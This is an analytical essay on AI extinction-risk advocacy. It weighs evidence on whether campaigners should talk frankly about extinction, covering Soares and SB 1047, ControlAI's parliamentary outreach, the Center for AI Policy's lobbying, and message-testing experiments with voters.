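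He described a dinner with an elected official where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries. He feared that AI systems would improve themselves until a superintelligence wiped people out, and he thought this could start within three years.

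Soares's other evidence was the reaction to advance copies of his and Yudkowsky's book, which argues bluntly that superintelligence would kill everyone. Of the about seven national security professionals they approached, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. He admitted that the evidence was filtered in other ways. Few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied, most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would endorse it in public.

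That last fact matters more than Soares allowed. A private compliment carries no risk for a politician and a public endorsement carries some, so the gap suggests that officials still expected agreeing in public to hurt them. The dinner guests were also not a random sample, since people who agree to read a book about extinction are more likely than others to take the idea seriously. The evidence shows that some officials were ahead of the advocates who were trying to ease them into the subject, but it gives little indication of how many.

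Soares and a friend who had helped draft SB 1047 tried to test the idea against the bill's failure. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to demand stronger rules. After Governor Newsom's veto, the friend thought this advice had been completely wrong, because a slightly weaker bill might have become law. Soares thought the veto supported him. Senator Ted Cruz and JD Vance had criticised AI regulation as a gift to China or to established companies, which suggested to him that they saw AI as an ordinary industry and the regulation as an ordinary attempt to protect it. He argued that politicians could hardly be expected to see an emergency when the proposed remedy was an annual report, and that such a modest request looked suspicious because people who really believed everyone might die would ask for more.

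Soares undersold the bill, which asked for much more than annual reports. He also recognised that he and his friend had each taken the same event as confirmation of their own view, so it couldn't show which of them was right. The friend later said the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" their sense of what people in Washington would accept, but added that plain speech working in 2025 didn't prove it would have worked in 2023.

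Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gave four reasons against leading with safer subjects such as deepfakes, job losses or bioterrorism:

- People notice when somebody is making an argument that they consider secondary, and stop trusting them.
- The disguise is probably unnecessary, since frank conversations with officials have mostly gone well.
- Measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence.
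- There may not be time to lead people step by step from familiar dangers to unfamiliar ones.

Soares had watched friends in Washington present AI mainly as a bioterrorism risk for years, and as far as he could tell it had achieved nothing that would prevent superintelligence. He was probably right, though SB 53 and the EU's code of practice cover loss of control as well as weapons. In 2026, fear of hacking finally moved the Trump administration to act, which suggests that concrete dangers get results. But its tests covered only hacking, as Soares had predicted would happen when people ask for help with the wrong problem.

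Some readers agreed with Soares's general point but objected to how he applied it. One thought people should confidently say whatever they believe, even if they don't believe everyone will die. They could say, for example, that the danger is real and society should do more about it. Another thought it was a mistake to present a belief as obvious to someone who doesn't share it, because the listener may feel stupid or decide the speaker is an ideologue. This reader preferred to state the concern plainly and say which parts might sound surprising.

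Soares accepted most of this. He used "courage" to mean naming the real problem, not adopting a particular tone. He thought a polite adviser could do that while telling a senator that he was free to disagree. He had less patience with people who privately think the danger is large but tell officials that even a tiny chance of disaster deserves attention. Another reader pointed out that many listeners have learned to ignore that argument because people use it to sell all sorts of things.

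### Who should pay to brief lawmakers?

ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of extinction from superintelligence, has tried Soares's approach on a larger scale. Between late 2024 and May 2025 its staff briefed more than 70 British lawmakers. Most knew AI mainly from occasional use of a chatbot, as had the congressional staff Wasil met two years earlier. ControlAI concluded that lawmakers were uninformed rather than hostile, and that many would publicly support action once someone explained the danger plainly. A team of three eventually persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures.

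*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* compares that outreach with eight other British campaigns, including Friends of the Earth's "Big Ask" on climate change and the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership. It looks at how fast each campaign recruited politicians, how many staff it had and what advantages it started with. ControlAI also led efforts that produced two debates in the House of Lords and, in March 2026, a cross-party amendment to a government bill in the Commons. The analysis concluded that more money for ControlAI's outreach would probably be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

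ControlAI's campaign is the best evidence so far that advocates can raise the risk of extinction with politicians without being laughed at, but it is much weaker evidence that doing so changes policy. Signing a statement commits a politician to little, and backbenchers can propose amendments that a government has no intention of accepting. The Big Ask is a useful comparison because it helped to produce the Climate Change Act of 2008. By the summer of 2026, the Labour government's promised bill on powerful AI models was still stalled, but this counts only a little against ControlAI's campaign, which was then less than two years old.

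Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small US organisation that lobbied Congress for binding AI safety laws. In a 2025 appeal for donations, he wrote that CAIP's usual kind of donor had turned it down and that it would have to close unless it found money within 30 days. He also announced a series of posts arguing that people worried about AI should spend more on advocacy and less on research.

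CAIP was under two years old and had never employed more than ten people full-time, but it had held 406 meetings in Congress. Two years after the Senate hearing with Altman, Green-Lowe found it "humbling and startling" how many congressional staff had never heard that AI could cause a catastrophe. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that officials had understood the warning and rejected it.

Green-Lowe's example of how little advocacy there was is the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a 2024 bill. It would have provided $5 million to develop ways for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA to check who their customers are, in case somebody used AI to design a biological weapon and then ordered the parts. He said CAIP was the only organisation listed as endorsing it, so a legislator looking for support would have found one small lobby group, even if researchers had written excellent papers about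 DNA screening. He argued that when nobody speaks up for a bill like this, Congress concludes that experts don't consider the risk important.

Unlike Wasil, CAIP also had a draft bill, published in April 2024. It would have made developers of the most advanced systems pay for private audits. A new government office could have checked the audits and blocked a model's release if it wasn't satisfied. The bill also covered liability for disasters and required reports from wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter. A year later, hoping to attract Republicans, CAIP revised it to rely more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. Green-Lowe wanted the government to be able to pause AI development, though he was not calling for a pause.

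Green-Lowe was raising money for his own organisation, CAIP, and most of his evidence was a count of activities. He acknowledged that even unwelcome groups can usually get a meeting with junior staff. His better evidence was that senior offices had asked CAIP for advice and that three had accepted its edits to their bills. None of those bills passed, which he blamed on an exceptionally unproductive Congress. He couldn't name the offices without breaking Washington conventions, so donors had to take the most important part of his case largely on trust.

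If funders also doubted that a ten-person group could matter when thousands of lobbyists were working on AI, that was as much a reason to spend more on advocacy as to spend nothing. Green-Lowe's best argument was that laws last longer than executive orders. A president can cancel an executive order in a day, as Trump did, while Congress rarely repeals its own laws. If that is right, quiet influence in the executive branch was always easy to undo, and slow work in Congress looks better than its record so far suggests.

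Some of the reluctance goes beyond CAIP. A commenter on *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy* thought people who work on existential risk were still unconvinced about involving the public at all, and knew of unfunded projects that could have spread awareness widely. In the discussion around *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a critic made a serious argument for that caution, comparing public opposition to AI to a big blob of political will that more skilful players could take over. AI companies might set up a sham self-regulatory body, get it a role in deciding which research was allowed, and use it to shut out their competitors. That risk seems a better reason to have draft laws ready than to avoid the public.

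### Which warnings move voters?

In *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026), Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours noted that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. He thought that if it were, the public as a whole could have more influence than the AI companies. Politicians are afraid of voters, and especially of being blamed for a disaster that somebody warned them about.

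A trial by the Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, tested which warnings make people willing to act. In March 2026 it reported results from 3,467 British adults, whom it had assigned at random to spend time reading about different harms from AI. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which stops people from choosing whichever analysis gives the most exciting answer. They then measured willingness to act on an index. Some of the scores were:

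| Harm from AI | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

Extinction came last of all the harms tested. The top score is 100, so the index is probably relative, and a score of 14 doesn't mean that only 14 percent of people would act. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which makes the trial more convincing than a survey that only asks people what they might do.

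In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its Manifund funding proposal for what appears to be the same project, the Lab had acknowledged that the project could fail because messages that work in an experiment may not work in real campaigns. People in the trial read what the researchers gave them, but people outside it would have to notice the message first. Signing an online petition also takes far less effort than joining a campaign.

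Other evidence agrees with the main result. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that job losses and harm to children did best and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The largest protest against AI in Britain, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people at its peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. PauseAI, which campaigns mainly about extinction, helped organise it, but many who came were worried about water use, data centres or their livelihoods as illustrators. The same article cites Social Change Lab research in which autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. Warnings about weapons can therefore frighten people even though warnings about environmental damage are better at getting them to act, so a poll about fear is a poor guide to which campaign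 will work.

The trial is evidence against leading a mass campaign with extinction. It doesn't refute Soares, whose evidence was about officials, and ControlAI recruited its parliamentarians by talking about extinction. Legislators have time for a half-hour briefing and can act on what they hear. Voters who read that AI might kill everyone have no obvious next step, whereas they can go to a meeting about a data centre planned nearby.

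It is less clear whether people who join over electricity bills would ever support rules for superintelligence. Someone who spent about a year at PauseAI used to think they would, just as people who become vegan for environmental reasons often come to accept the moral ones, but no longer thinks relying on this is a good strategy. Campaigners who are frank about extinction need not lose these people, though. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms.

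For some policies, the choice of message may hardly matter. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that Americans supported six proposed measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reports of worrying incidents, a "kill switch" for use in a crisis and tighter controls on chip exports. Campaigners for these measures can talk about whatever their audience cares about. But none of the six would stop companies from trying to build superintelligence, and voters are unlikely to accept the drawbacks of a worldwide halt unless they have been told what it is meant to prevent.
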